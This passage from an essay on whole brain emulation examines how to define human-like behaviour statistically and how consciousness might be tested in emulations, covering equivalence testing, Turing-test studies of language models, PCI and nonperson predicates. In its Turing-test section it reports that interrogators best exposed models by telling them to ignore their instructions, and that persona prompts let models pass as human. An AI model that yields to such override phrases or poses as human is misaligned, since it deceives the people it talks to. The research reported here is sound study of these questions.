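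The total estimate can also change even if the model stays the same. If the laboratory moved its emulation from an ordinary computer to chips with a circuit for each neuron, a committed functionalist's estimate would not change, but anyone who gave IIT some chance of being true would have to raise theirs. A threshold for precautions based only on neuron count and model accuracy would not account for this change in hardware.

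## Can human-like behaviour be defined statistically?

On a functionalist view, an emulation has a mind only if it is accurate enough, so "accurate enough" needs a definition. Exactly matching the brain's activity can't be the standard, because a mouse's neurons fire differently each time it sees the same picture. A model that matched the first response spike for spike would be wrong about the second.

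Any definition of mouse-like or human-like behaviour therefore has to be statistical. It must describe the range of things a mouse or person might do, and state how far outside that range a model's behaviour may fall.

### Errors smaller than the brain's own noise

The strict definition of simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom give has two tolerances. The model's starting state *X*(0) may differ from the brain's state *x*(0) by a small amount ε₂, and afterwards the two must stay within ε₁ of each other:

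$$X(0) = x(0) + \varepsilon_2, \qquad |x(t) - X(t)| < \varepsilon_1$$

In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially, so no model can meet this condition for long. If the error doubled every 50 milliseconds, an initial error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the signal in about 1.5 seconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only another half second.

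Sandberg and Bostrom's softer, noise-based standard avoids this problem, because two runs of a real brain from the same starting state would also diverge.

Experimenters can't return a living brain to an earlier state to see what else it might have done, so they repeat a stimulus many times and treat the variation in the responses as noise. Some of that variation, though, comes from the animal getting bored or sleepy.

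A model can meet the softer standard in every part and still fail it as a whole, because noise tends to average out and a consistent error does not. Suppose that each of a neuron's 1,000 equal synapses varies randomly by 5% from one moment to the next, and that a model makes every synapse 1% too strong. At any single synapse, the error is only a fifth of the noise. But when the neuron adds up its inputs, the random variations mostly cancel, leaving noise of about 0.16% (5% divided by the square root of 1,000). The model's errors are all in the same direction, so the total is still 1% too high, which is about six times the noise.

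### The noise ceiling

Neuroscientists already allow for noise when they score models of small parts of the brain. They use a noise ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect model could get, given how much the recorded responses vary.

To estimate the highest score a model could reach, researchers show an animal each picture many times, divide the trials into two halves, and average the responses to each picture in each half. If the two sets of averages correlate at *r*, a perfect model would correlate at about √*r* with either of them. With an *r* of 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8, so a model that scores 0.6 has reached 75% of it.

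Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that this ceiling is not enough. Even without noise, one mouse's brain would not perfectly predict another's, because the two brains are different. They propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than two brains differ from each other. Their full test applies this to internal activity as well as behaviour, since two systems can behave alike for different reasons.

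The researcher first chooses a measure of distance, such as how badly one animal's responses predict another's after correcting for noise, and calculates it for every pair of animals. The researcher then calculates the distance between the model and each animal. The model passes if the two sets of distances do not differ significantly in a statistical test and the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from one another.

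By this standard, models of some brain regions are already close. In the part of a macaque's visual cortex that helps it recognise objects, the best models predict responses about 90% as well as another macaque's brain does. Models of a mouse's visual cortex do nearly as well. Models of a primate's frontal cortex and of human hearing and language areas fall far short.

Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the test can be too easy. If the recordings are noisy or include few neurons, brains will look less alike than they are, and a less accurate model can pass. They attribute this to the data rather than the test, and suggest checking whether brains look more alike as researchers add more neurons and pictures. A model might even predict each brain better than another brain can, because it resembles the average of all the brains. So for models that are meant to vary, they suggest a stricter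 version of the test, in which copies of the model would have to differ from one another as much as real animals do.

This standard is sensible for an emulation of a generic mouse or human, but much too loose for an emulation of a particular person. An emulation of Alice that differed from her as much as a stranger does would pass, but Sandberg and Bostrom's fifth level requires the emulation to be more like Alice than like anyone else. It would be better to compare how much the emulation differs from Alice with how much Alice herself changes from one month to the next.

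### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Under Feather and colleagues' definition, a model passes partly because a test found no difference, but a test can miss a real difference.

Suppose that emulated people score 0.2 standard deviations lower than living people on a memory test. (On an IQ scale, that would be three points.) A team compares *n* emulations with *n* people. The expected difference, in units of its standard error, is

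$$0.2 \times \sqrt{n/2}$$

With 50 in each group, this comes to 1, but a result usually has to reach about 1.96 to count as significant. The team would therefore detect the difference only about 17% of the time. With 2,000 in each group, this comes to 6.3, and the team would detect the difference almost every time.

The emulations are equally human-like in both experiments. If "human-like" meant "not significantly different from humans", a laboratory could make its emulations human-like by testing fewer of them. A very large study would detect even trivial differences, so no model would pass.

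A better method is equivalence testing, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that two groups are alike. Drug regulators use it to compare generic medicines with the originals. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, then have to show that the true difference is smaller, usually by checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerated range.

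Suppose that the team will tolerate 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, and that both experiments happen to find a difference of exactly 0.2.

| | 50 per group | 2,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.13 to 0.53 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Equivalence test | Equivalence not shown | Equivalent |

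The two methods lead to opposite conclusions in both experiments. With 50 per group, the team could not have shown equivalence even if the observed difference had been zero, because the interval would still have extended to 0.33.

Equivalence testing requires researchers to choose how much difference to tolerate. Feather and colleagues' idea helps here, because the ordinary variation between brains is a natural yardstick. A laboratory could require strong evidence that the model's average distance from real brains exceeds the average distance between real brains by less than some small amount *m*. It would need many brains, because the 45 pairs that ten animals make still come from only ten animals.

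The value of *m* would depend on the purpose. Someone using an emulation to test epilepsy drugs can find out how much inaccuracy makes its predictions unreliable. Nobody can yet do the same for experience, because nobody knows which inaccuracies would change what an emulation feels, or whether it feels anything.

### Almost nobody is normal in every way

A laboratory would want to measure many aspects of human behaviour, not just memory. It might define "normal" on each measure as the range of the middle 90% of people, and call an emulation human-like if it is normal on all of them.

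With 100 independent measures, the chance that a real person would pass is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027$$

or about one in 38,000. A typical person would fall outside the normal range on about ten of the measures, and most people on somewhere between four and sixteen. An emulation that was outside it on ten would be quite ordinary. One that was normal on all 100 would be very unusual.

Real measures are not independent. People who do well on one memory test, for example, tend to do well on another. More people would therefore pass than this calculation suggests, but the rule would still reject a great many for having a few oddities.

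Checking each score separately would also miss some very strange emulations. A fairly low score for repeating numbers forwards is normal, and so is a fairly high score for repeating them backwards, but hardly anyone has both, because backwards is harder. A good definition has to cover the whole profile of scores, including which ones occur together. That takes far more data, because 100 measures form 4,950 pairs, each with its own correlation, and combinations of three or more add to that.

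### What to put in the tests

Linssen and Koene propose two sets of tests for whole brain emulations, one for the activity of the network and one for behaviour.

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Firing | How often neurons fire, and how the gaps between spikes vary |
| Coordination | Whether neurons fire together, keep time with a rhythm, or repeat patterns |
| Response to stimulation | How complex the network's activity becomes after an input |
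| Memory | Saying whether each letter matches the one shown several steps earlier |
| Planning and flexibility | Working out a card-sorting rule from feedback, then noticing that it has changed |
| Attention | Naming the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in green |
| Space and movement | Mazes, rotating shapes in the mind, putting pegs in a board |
| Language and social understanding | Retelling a story, working out what someone else believes |
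| The individual | Personal memories, and skills from the person's own job |

The aim is to match the original person rather than to get a high score, so if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Linssen and Koene expect that living as an emulation would change someone's personality and goals, so they suggest testing straight after the upload.

Some of the network tests are probably much more informative than others. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) describes a simple model built from the complete wiring of a fly larva's brain, with no parameters fitted to data, and compares it with rewired versions that kept the same numbers and strengths of connections. Almost any such wiring gave the same overall amplification of inputs and the same number of independent patterns of activity. The exact wiring affected where signals travelled and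 which neurons dominated the main patterns. A model with the wrong wiring could therefore pass a test of overall activity, but it would be less likely to pass one that followed a particular signal through the network.

Linssen and Koene say that some of these tests may overlap, and that it's unclear what score should count as adequate. They suggest running altered versions of a model, with longer time steps or less precise numbers, for comparison. If a crude version scores as well as the best one, either the extra detail doesn't matter or the test can't detect the difference.

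They conclude that even a comprehensive set of tests is "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging an emulation's fidelity. Passing the tests would show even less about whether the emulation has a mind, because none of the tests of memory, planning or movement measures experience. Passing is also not necessary for having a mind. Babies and people with advanced dementia would fail most of the behavioural tests, and a faithful emulation of a mouse would fail nearly all of them.

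### Compared with whom?

Scores on such tests are meaningful only when compared with those of a reference population. Linssen and Koene point out that published norms are likely to be misleading for people who are culturally distinct from the people the tests were developed on. They add that recommendations for assessing such people are relatively recent.

The same behaviour can count as human-like when compared with one population but not another, and a more varied population makes the standard easier to meet. Suppose an emulation takes 40 milliseconds longer than average to press a button. Among students whose reaction times have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, it is one standard deviation slower than average. Among adults of all ages with the same average but a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, it is only 0.4 standard deviations slower.

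A broad reference population is fairer than a sample of students, because nobody should have to resemble a student to count as behaving like a human. But it is less useful for detecting errors in an emulation of one person, because that person's own past scores are a far better reference. A generic emulation has no past scores, so its builders could compare it with people of a similar age and background. However, it might not have either, especially if they filled in its wiring from averages.

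No existing population has lived as software. An emulation that runs at a tenth of normal speed will fail every reaction-time test unless the testers adjust for its speed, which seems fair. It is harder to judge an emulation that becomes withdrawn after a month without a body, because a living person might do the same and there are no norms for people in that situation.

### Situations nobody has tested

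A model may match a person in every test but behave quite differently in a situation the tests did not include. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a separate scale, running from behaving correctly in a few familiar situations to behaving correctly in unfamiliar ones. Their language model trained on a diary does well in familiar situations but fails in unfamiliar ones.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues report a clear example from neural data in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They trained a standard artificial network and a network with some biological constraints to reproduce recordings from the cortex. The standard network matched the recordings better on ordinary trials that neither network had seen. But when the experimenters used light to interfere with the real neurons, the biologically constrained network predicted the effects better.

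A laboratory that had tested the models only on ordinary trials would have picked the wrong one. This is a serious problem for testing drugs on emulations, because a drug is also an interference, and it may be new to the model.

Systems can differ in ways that show only when they are disturbed. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons with very different internal properties can behave identically in isolation but respond very differently to the same disturbance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how researchers can use disturbances to detect hidden properties. In a network that produces a rhythm, injecting a small current shifts the timing, and the size of the shift shows how strongly particular neurons are connected.

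Zanichelli and colleagues want evaluations to test a model's responses to controlled interference in addition to its predictions of ordinary activity. Including interference makes a test much harder to pass by luck, but the test still can't cover every situation. Feather and colleagues accept this limit, which they say applies to all empirical science. Experiments can rule models out, but a model that has matched all the data so far may still fail the next experiment.

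A usable definition would therefore have to specify the population and situations it covers, what it measures, and how much difference it allows. For example, "human-like in a five-minute conversation with a stranger" could be a good definition.

### Different circuits, same rhythm

Even a very close match may be weak evidence of what is happening inside the model. The classic demonstration concerns a small group of neurons that control part of a lobster's stomach and fire in a repeating three-part pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

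Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of two of the neurons, six versions of the third, and five or six strengths for each synapse, and ran all 20,250,000 possible circuits. They also measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters. They counted a simulated rhythm as normal if each feature was within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters.

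Of the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. These included every possible combination of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. Two circuits produced nearly identical rhythms even though every property the team compared differed at least threefold. Even when the team picked one circuit and kept only those within 10% of it on all 15 features, hundreds remained, and most of their synapses still varied across the whole range.

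This test of output was demanding, perhaps too demanding. If the 15 features were independent and followed a bell curve, only about half of real lobsters would pass. The features overlap a good deal, so the real share is probably higher. Yet researchers could infer almost nothing from the test about the strength of most synapses.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues had themselves pointed out that real circuits must also work when neuromodulators change their properties, which might rule out many of the 452,516 model circuits. These are good reasons for caution about lobsters, but they matter less for emulation. The concern there is that a model could match an animal's output with the wrong circuit, and the simulations show this can happen whether or not real lobsters vary so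 widely. A later study of simulated pyloric circuits, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also found that circuits with similar rhythms could have very different parameters.

An emulation would have one big advantage over these models, because its builders would know the wiring. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied how much this helps. They trained a "student" artificial network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which stood in for a real brain. The two networks had the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, to mimic a case where researchers have a connectome and little else. The wiring was often not enough to determine the teacher's activity, but recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could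 remove the ambiguity.

Recordings without the wiring are less reliable. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that a student network trained on only some of a teacher network's neurons can work differently from the teacher, even if the two have the same general design.

The wiring can also do much to help predict a circuit's activity if researchers know what the circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of a fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The network predicted the responses of many of the fly's real neurons. This is encouraging for emulation, but the visual system has an unusually clear function, and nobody can specify a task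 for a whole human brain.

Together, these studies suggest that matching behaviour is much stronger evidence of a matching mechanism when the model also has the right wiring, some of its individual neurons match, and it still matches after someone interferes with it.

### Language models and the Turing test

The best-known behavioural definition of human-likeness is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

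In an easier version of the Turing test, the interrogator talks to only one partner and decides whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran the full version with 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. Some of the language models were told to act like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and rarely writes more than five words. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, over 1,023 games.

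| System | Overall | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Both models passed when they had the persona, because interrogators could not reliably pick out the human. Jones and Bergen recognise that passing means the interrogators failed to find a difference, so they included ELIZA to show that the interrogators could spot a poor imitation. This was a good precaution, but it doesn't show that they could have spotted a good imitation. Students picked LLaMa with the persona as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%.

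If GPT-4.5 were indistinguishable from a person, interrogators would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they could tell the two apart but usually mistook the machine for the human. No system in the table would pass an equivalence test that defined "indistinguishable" as a true rate between 40% and 60%. GPT-4.5 would fail because interrogators picked it too often. Turing's test is a fair measure of whether a machine can fool people, which is what he proposed, but fooling people is not the same as behaving as they do.

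The interrogators' methods help explain the result. They made small talk in 61% of games and often based their verdicts on writing style or the flow of the conversation. Few asked questions that required knowledge or reasoning. They did best when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore its instructions. Both tactics are interventions, like interfering with a circuit.

These tests also measure resemblance to people in general. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, a convincing invented character is not a copy of anyone. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original person try to tell the emulation's answers from that person's. This test would be much harder to pass, especially if it lasted for weeks and included questions about things the person had never written down.

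### When a match is good evidence

Nobody concludes from GPT-4.5's success that it works like a brain. It learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it would probably write like a human whatever was going on inside it. In general, a match is evidence for a shared mechanism only to the extent that a system with a different mechanism would have been less likely to produce it:

$$\frac{P(\text{same mechanism} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{different mechanism} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{same mechanism})}{P(\text{different mechanism})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{same mechanism})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different mechanism})}$$

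For a system trained on human conversation, the last fraction is close to one, and an observer can learn almost nothing about the system's mechanism from its conversation. But if an emulation built only from a brain scan and recordings of cells began to talk sensibly about its childhood without being trained to talk, the fraction would be enormous, because a network with the wrong mechanism would almost never do this by accident.

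Most emulations will fall between these extremes, because their builders will tune them to match recordings and behaviour. A match to something the builders tuned for is much weaker evidence than a match to something they didn't. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues is convincing because the team adjusted one parameter to match the activity of one motor neuron, then tested the model's predictions about many other neurons. Eon's virtual fly also walks, but this is unconvincing because its leg controller had learned to imitate walking flies.

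The same reasoning applies to a mind created by accident. If a laboratory has tuned its mouse emulation to flinch, the flinching is weak evidence that it feels pain. If the emulation also starts guarding an injured paw without being tuned to do so, the researchers have much more reason to worry.

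## Which tests could detect a mind inside an emulation?

If an emulated mouse guards an injured paw without being tuned to do so, its builders have reason to worry, but they would still want more direct evidence that it feels something. Researchers have developed several tests for consciousness, mostly for animals and patients who cannot speak, but nobody has validated any of them for software.

*Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) compares such tests by their target population, their sensitivity (the share of conscious systems that pass), their specificity (the share of unconscious systems that fail), and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. A test that works well in one population may be useless in another. In the command-following test, doctors ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis and look for the brain activity that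 healthy people show when they do the same. A patient who passes is almost certainly conscious, though some conscious patients fail because they can't hear or understand the request. A chatbot also follows commands, but Bayne and colleagues find it implausible that this is reliable evidence of consciousness.

### Perturbational complexity

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) requires no cooperation from the patient. A researcher stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse through the skull and records the electrical response for about 300 milliseconds, using some 60 electrodes on the scalp. Software estimates which parts of the cortex responded and when, and discards anything that doesn't stand out statistically from the background. This leaves a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. The software then compresses the grid, much as a computer compresses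 a file:

$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}$$

*L* is the number of entries in the grid, and *c* is the number of distinct patterns the compression program finds in it. *H* measures how evenly the grid mixes ones and zeros, and dividing by it stops a grid from scoring low merely because few places responded.

In deep sleep, the pulse produces a brief local response or a wave that looks much the same everywhere. Both compress well, so the score is low. In an awake brain, activity spreads and each region responds differently. Awake people score somewhere in the middle, because a score of one would mean that the regions responded independently or at random.

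Researchers generally take an index value below 0.31 as a sign of unconsciousness, according to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* (2016) gives a range of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in a vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no awareness, and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious patients, who show faint and unstable signs of awareness. A quicker version of the index, which needs fewer electrodes, has a sensitivity of 91.9%, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review. But it also gives some vegetative patients high scores. These scores might be false alarms, or the patients might be conscious and unable to show it. Doctors want the test because they can't otherwise tell which patients are conscious, but that also means they can't measure its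 specificity in these patients.

Brown, Paul and Birch (2024), in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, ask whether PCI tracks experience or only states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness, which might occur with or without experience. Drugs can help to separate experience from these states. According to *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025), ketamine can leave someone unresponsive but still able to have experiences, while propofol and xenon produce unconsciousness resembling deep sleep. Bayne and colleagues are encouraged that complexity measures have made successful predictions across sleep, anaesthesia, hallucinatory states and coma. That record is fairly good, but it comes entirely from living brains.

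Modellers can run the procedure on a simulated brain more easily than doctors can on a patient, because they can stimulate any part and record all the others. In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (2023), a simulated brain scored higher in wake-like states than in sleep-like ones. The score dropped sharply as the modellers raised a single parameter controlling how much neurons tire after firing. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) describes 90-node models fitted to individual people. On the study's own scale, the average score was 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones. The groups overlapped so much that a random score from a healthy person's model would exceed one from an unresponsive patient's only about two times in three.

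Few people would call a 90-node model conscious in any of its states, and even simpler networks can score high. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained small software agents to act in a grid world, then disturbed their internal activity and compressed the activity that followed.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Signals travel only forwards | 0.84 |
| Has feedback | 0.78 |
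| Has a global workspace, a small store that broadcasts its contents to the rest of the system | 0.33 |

These scores aren't on the clinical scale, and Phua states that none of the agents is conscious. But their order is a problem for using PCI on software, because integrated information theory (IIT) would give the top-scoring agent a Φ of zero, and global workspace theory would favour the agent that scored lowest. Phua suggests that a shared broadcast makes the units' activity repetitive, so it compresses better than disorganised activity.

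PCI therefore seems much better at comparing two states of one brain than at comparing a brain with a program. Researchers could check whether a mouse emulation's score matches an awake mouse's and changes under simulated anaesthesia as a living mouse's does under real anaesthesia. A match would be good evidence that the emulation is faithful, and a functionalist could count it as some evidence of consciousness. A proponent of IIT could not, even though IIT inspired the index, because the theory ties consciousness to the computer's physical circuits and the researchers would have disturbed only the simulated neurons.

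### Indicators from theories of consciousness

Researchers can also look inside a system for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 such indicators, including feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones, a workspace with limited capacity, monitoring of the system's own states, a model of its own attention, and learning to pursue goals. In The Conversation's *Why ChatGPT isn't conscious but future AI systems might be*, members of the team explain that they avoided criteria such as holding a conversation because these are human-centred and easy to fake.

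A similar team, now including Chalmers, developed the method further in a 2025 journal article. According to The Debrief's *We Need a Way to Detect Conscious AI Before It's Too Late* (2026), no single indicator is decisive. Each one should raise or lower an assessor's estimate of the chance of consciousness, depending on how plausible the theory behind it is.

Such a list can only be as good as the theories behind it. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously, and many of these describe healthy adult humans without specifying what would count as a workspace, for example, in anything else. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) points out that assessors who start from different theories may reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Choosing between the theories also risks circularity, because scientists would first need to know which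 systems are conscious.

Very simple programs can have some of the indicators. Phua gave one agent a "self-model" that monitored its internal state, and the agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the self-model hardly changed the agent's accuracy (88.5% to 88.2%) but lowered that score to exactly 0.5. This is real self-monitoring, but few people would worry about switching the program off. Butlin and colleagues could fairly reply that they never meant one indicator to be enough.

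An accurate emulation of a whole brain would have whichever of these features the brain has, so the list is more useful for finding out what an inaccurate model lacks. That could be difficult in a model with millions of neurons copied from a scan, because nobody has labelled the workspace. Phua had built the workspace, and so knew where it was and could switch it off, but these researchers would have to find it by cutting connections and seeing which information stopped spreading. Experiments on living mice could help. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test two of the main theories in mice and monkeys.

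### Pain and learning in animals

Since animals can't describe pain, biologists look for behaviour that is hard to explain as a reflex. For example, hermit crabs given small electric shocks are less likely to abandon a good shell than a poor one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell. Other signs include guarding a wound and choosing food that contains a painkiller when injured.

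Brown and colleagues sort tests for animal consciousness into five groups: special forms of learning, using emotional information in decisions, signs of imagining possible actions, monitoring one's own knowledge, and dream-like sleep. One well-known proposal is based on unlimited associative learning, a set of learning abilities. An animal with these abilities can link a new combination of sights to a delayed reward, then change its behaviour when the combination no longer brings the reward. Supporters think the mechanism behind them is enough for at least minimal consciousness.

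Nobody can check independently whether a crab feels pain, so scientists have to see whether different tests agree. Bayne and colleagues would start with healthy adults and extend the tests to other cases step by step, correcting them against one another each time. They compare this with the thermometer. Its inventors relied on people's sense of hot and cold, but scientists now trust the instrument more. Brown and colleagues accept the method but want a wide range of animals included from the start, because animals can take so many different tests. Their order is more useful for anyone with a mouse emulation, because the emulation's closest relative is a mouse and a laboratory could give both the same tests.

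An emulation with a good virtual body could take most of these tests, but a failure might reveal little. If its synapses can't change, it will fail every test of lasting learning, whether or not it feels anything. If the model leaves out the chemistry that opioids act on, the emulation can't get relief from morphine, so it would have no reason to choose the drugged food even if it were in pain.

### Asking the system, and Schneider's two tests

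The usual way to find out whether an adult human is conscious is to ask, but a language model's answer is much weaker evidence. The philosopher Jonathan Birch told Scientific American that a model that reports pain may simply be mimicking what it predicts a person will find satisfying (*Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*).

Some researchers have therefore looked inside the models for signs of sincerity. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes a "lie detector" study in which models that claimed to be conscious seemed to think they were telling the truth, and models that denied it seemed to think they were lying. By contrast, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) reports no reliable evidence of such sincerity. It also discusses a proposal by Perez and Long to train models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, in the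 hope that the models will then answer more accurately about states that nobody can check.

An emulated person's reports would be much better evidence, at least for a functionalist, because they would come from the same organisation as the original person's. Researchers could check some of them by asking whether the emulation saw a faint flash and comparing the answer with activity in its visual cortex. But someone who agrees with Seth would expect an emulation to give the same answers even if it experienced nothing. The method also wouldn't work on a mouse emulation, which couldn't answer questions.

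The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests meant to avoid these problems. In the AI consciousness test, researchers keep a system "boxed", with no access to what people have written about consciousness. The system passes if it comes to understand and use concepts of inner experience, for instance by wondering whether it could survive without its body. Passing would be impressive in an AI that nobody had taught about minds, but the test can't work for an emulated adult, because the emulation would have the original person's memories of hearing people talk about experience since childhood.

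In Schneider's chip test, a surgeon replaces a part of someone's brain that supports conscious experience with a silicon chip, and the person reports whether anything has changed. If part of their experience disappears, and no better chip restores it, that kind of chip may be unable to support consciousness. If nothing changes, that is some reason to think it can. The test assesses the chip's material, so a positive result would not show that any particular program running on it is conscious.

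The result would be hard to interpret. As in Chalmers's thought experiment, a person whose chip does exactly what the tissue did will report no change, whatever they experience. If the chip does something slightly different, they may report a change because the chip is faulty rather than because silicon is the wrong material. The test might still persuade people, because it is hard to doubt a patient who insists that everything looks normal. But nobody has run the test, and a software emulation differs from a brain in more than its material.

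### The gaming problem

Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call the difficulty with chatbots the "gaming problem". In an essay carried by YFile (2023), they describe how a system that feels nothing can use human-generated training data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it is sentient. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone.

The problem affects more than speech. In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch says that an AI showing every marker of sentience may be sentient, or may have learned what persuades people. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, he says nobody has to worry that a mouse knows everything humans find persuasive. He therefore recommends looking beneath the behaviour of language models for "deep computational markers", such as the indicators of Butlin and colleagues.

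An emulation built from anatomy is closer to the mouse's case. Its builders copy neurons and synapses without using records of how animals in pain behave, so if it limps or guards a wound, that behaviour must come from the copied circuits. In a real mouse, the same circuits produce the same behaviour, and most people think they also produce pain. In the YFile essay, Andrews and Birch argue that nobody could dismiss precautions for such a copy just because it runs on silicon. They consider most AI research different because it doesn't copy the brain's organisation.

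Fitting the model to behaviour brings the problem back. If a modeller uses an optimisation program to find parameters that make the emulation react to injury like a mouse, the program will keep whatever values work, and the resulting mechanism may have nothing to do with pain. Nobody has trained the model on human text, but the program has still optimised it to show the marker. The same thing happens when builders replace a missing brain region with an artificial network trained to imitate it.

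The risk grows with the number of parameters that the modeller tunes. It is also higher when the model is fitted to videos of behaviour than to recordings of individual neurons, because only the recordings constrain the mechanism directly. A laboratory could protect some of its evidence by deciding in advance which markers it will never tune for. For example, it might fit the model to vision and walking and keep every reaction to injury for the final test. PCI needs the same protection, because an awake score is weak evidence if the team tuned the model until its activity looked awake.

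### A test for what is not a person

All these tests are meant to show that a mind is present. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that shows only that one is absent. He worried that a powerful AI might try to predict people by modelling them in such detail that some of the models would be people themselves, who would die when the AI discarded them. An AI that compared trillions of hypotheses could kill trillions of people this way without meaning to.

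A nonperson predicate is a rule *N* that takes a program *x* and returns 0 or 1. It must satisfy

$$N(x) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is not a person}$$

A result of 1 means only "don't know". The rule may return 1 for any number of programs that aren't people, but it must never return 0 for a program that is a person.

A test that only confirms that some things are not people could be easier to build than a full test for personhood, because it requires only one reliable fact about what every person must have. A biologist can tell that a brick isn't alive without a complete definition of life. Yudkowsky thinks that solving half of the problem of consciousness would be enough in theory, but he suspects that in practice nobody can clear up only half of the confusion. In 2008 he could offer only trivial tests of this kind.

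Yudkowsky (2015) writes in *Nonperson predicate* that a useful predicate must clear enough programs for someone to build a capable AI from them. It must also resist loopholes, because an AI under pressure to model humans accurately may end up with programs that the predicate wrongly clears. Butnaru, a commenter on LessWrong, adds that the predicate must not run a mind while checking for one. That rules out running an emulation for a while to see what it does.

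Several predicates can be used together, since a 0 from any one of them is enough to clear a program. But their errors add up. If each of ten predicates wrongly clears one person in a thousand, together they could wrongly clear up to one in a hundred.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that is also one-sided. They argue that a system can have agency only if its own activity changes its rules for processing information. A thermostat fails because its rules are fixed, and a brain passes. On their account, failing rules out agency, but passing doesn't prove it. If every person must be an agent, the test would be a nonperson predicate, and it might rule out that a brain model is a person if its synapses and other properties never change.

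But it would not show that such a model feels nothing, because a being might be able to suffer without being an agent in this sense. Yudkowsky's original idea has the same limit, since it concerns sapient beings. A perfect emulation of a mouse is "definitely not a person" because a mouse isn't one, yet it might be in pain. Brain emulation research therefore needs a predicate for sentience, which is harder to find because people disagree about what every sentient being must have. IIT requires physical feedback, Seth requires life, and others require a body. A cautious laboratory would clear a model only if, for every plausible theory, the model lacked something that theory requires. A small network without feedback might qualify, but an accurate model of a mouse's brain would not, since it would have everything a functionalist requires.

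### One mouse cortex, several verdicts

Suppose a laboratory builds a model of a mouse's entire cortex, with accurate wiring and ten million neurons. The model has no body and no other brain regions, and its synapses do not change. A program feeds it rough substitutes for the signals that the cortex normally receives from elsewhere. The team has tuned the model to match recordings from awake mice.

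| Test | Probable result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| PCI | A high score, like an awake mouse's | The team tuned the model to awake activity |
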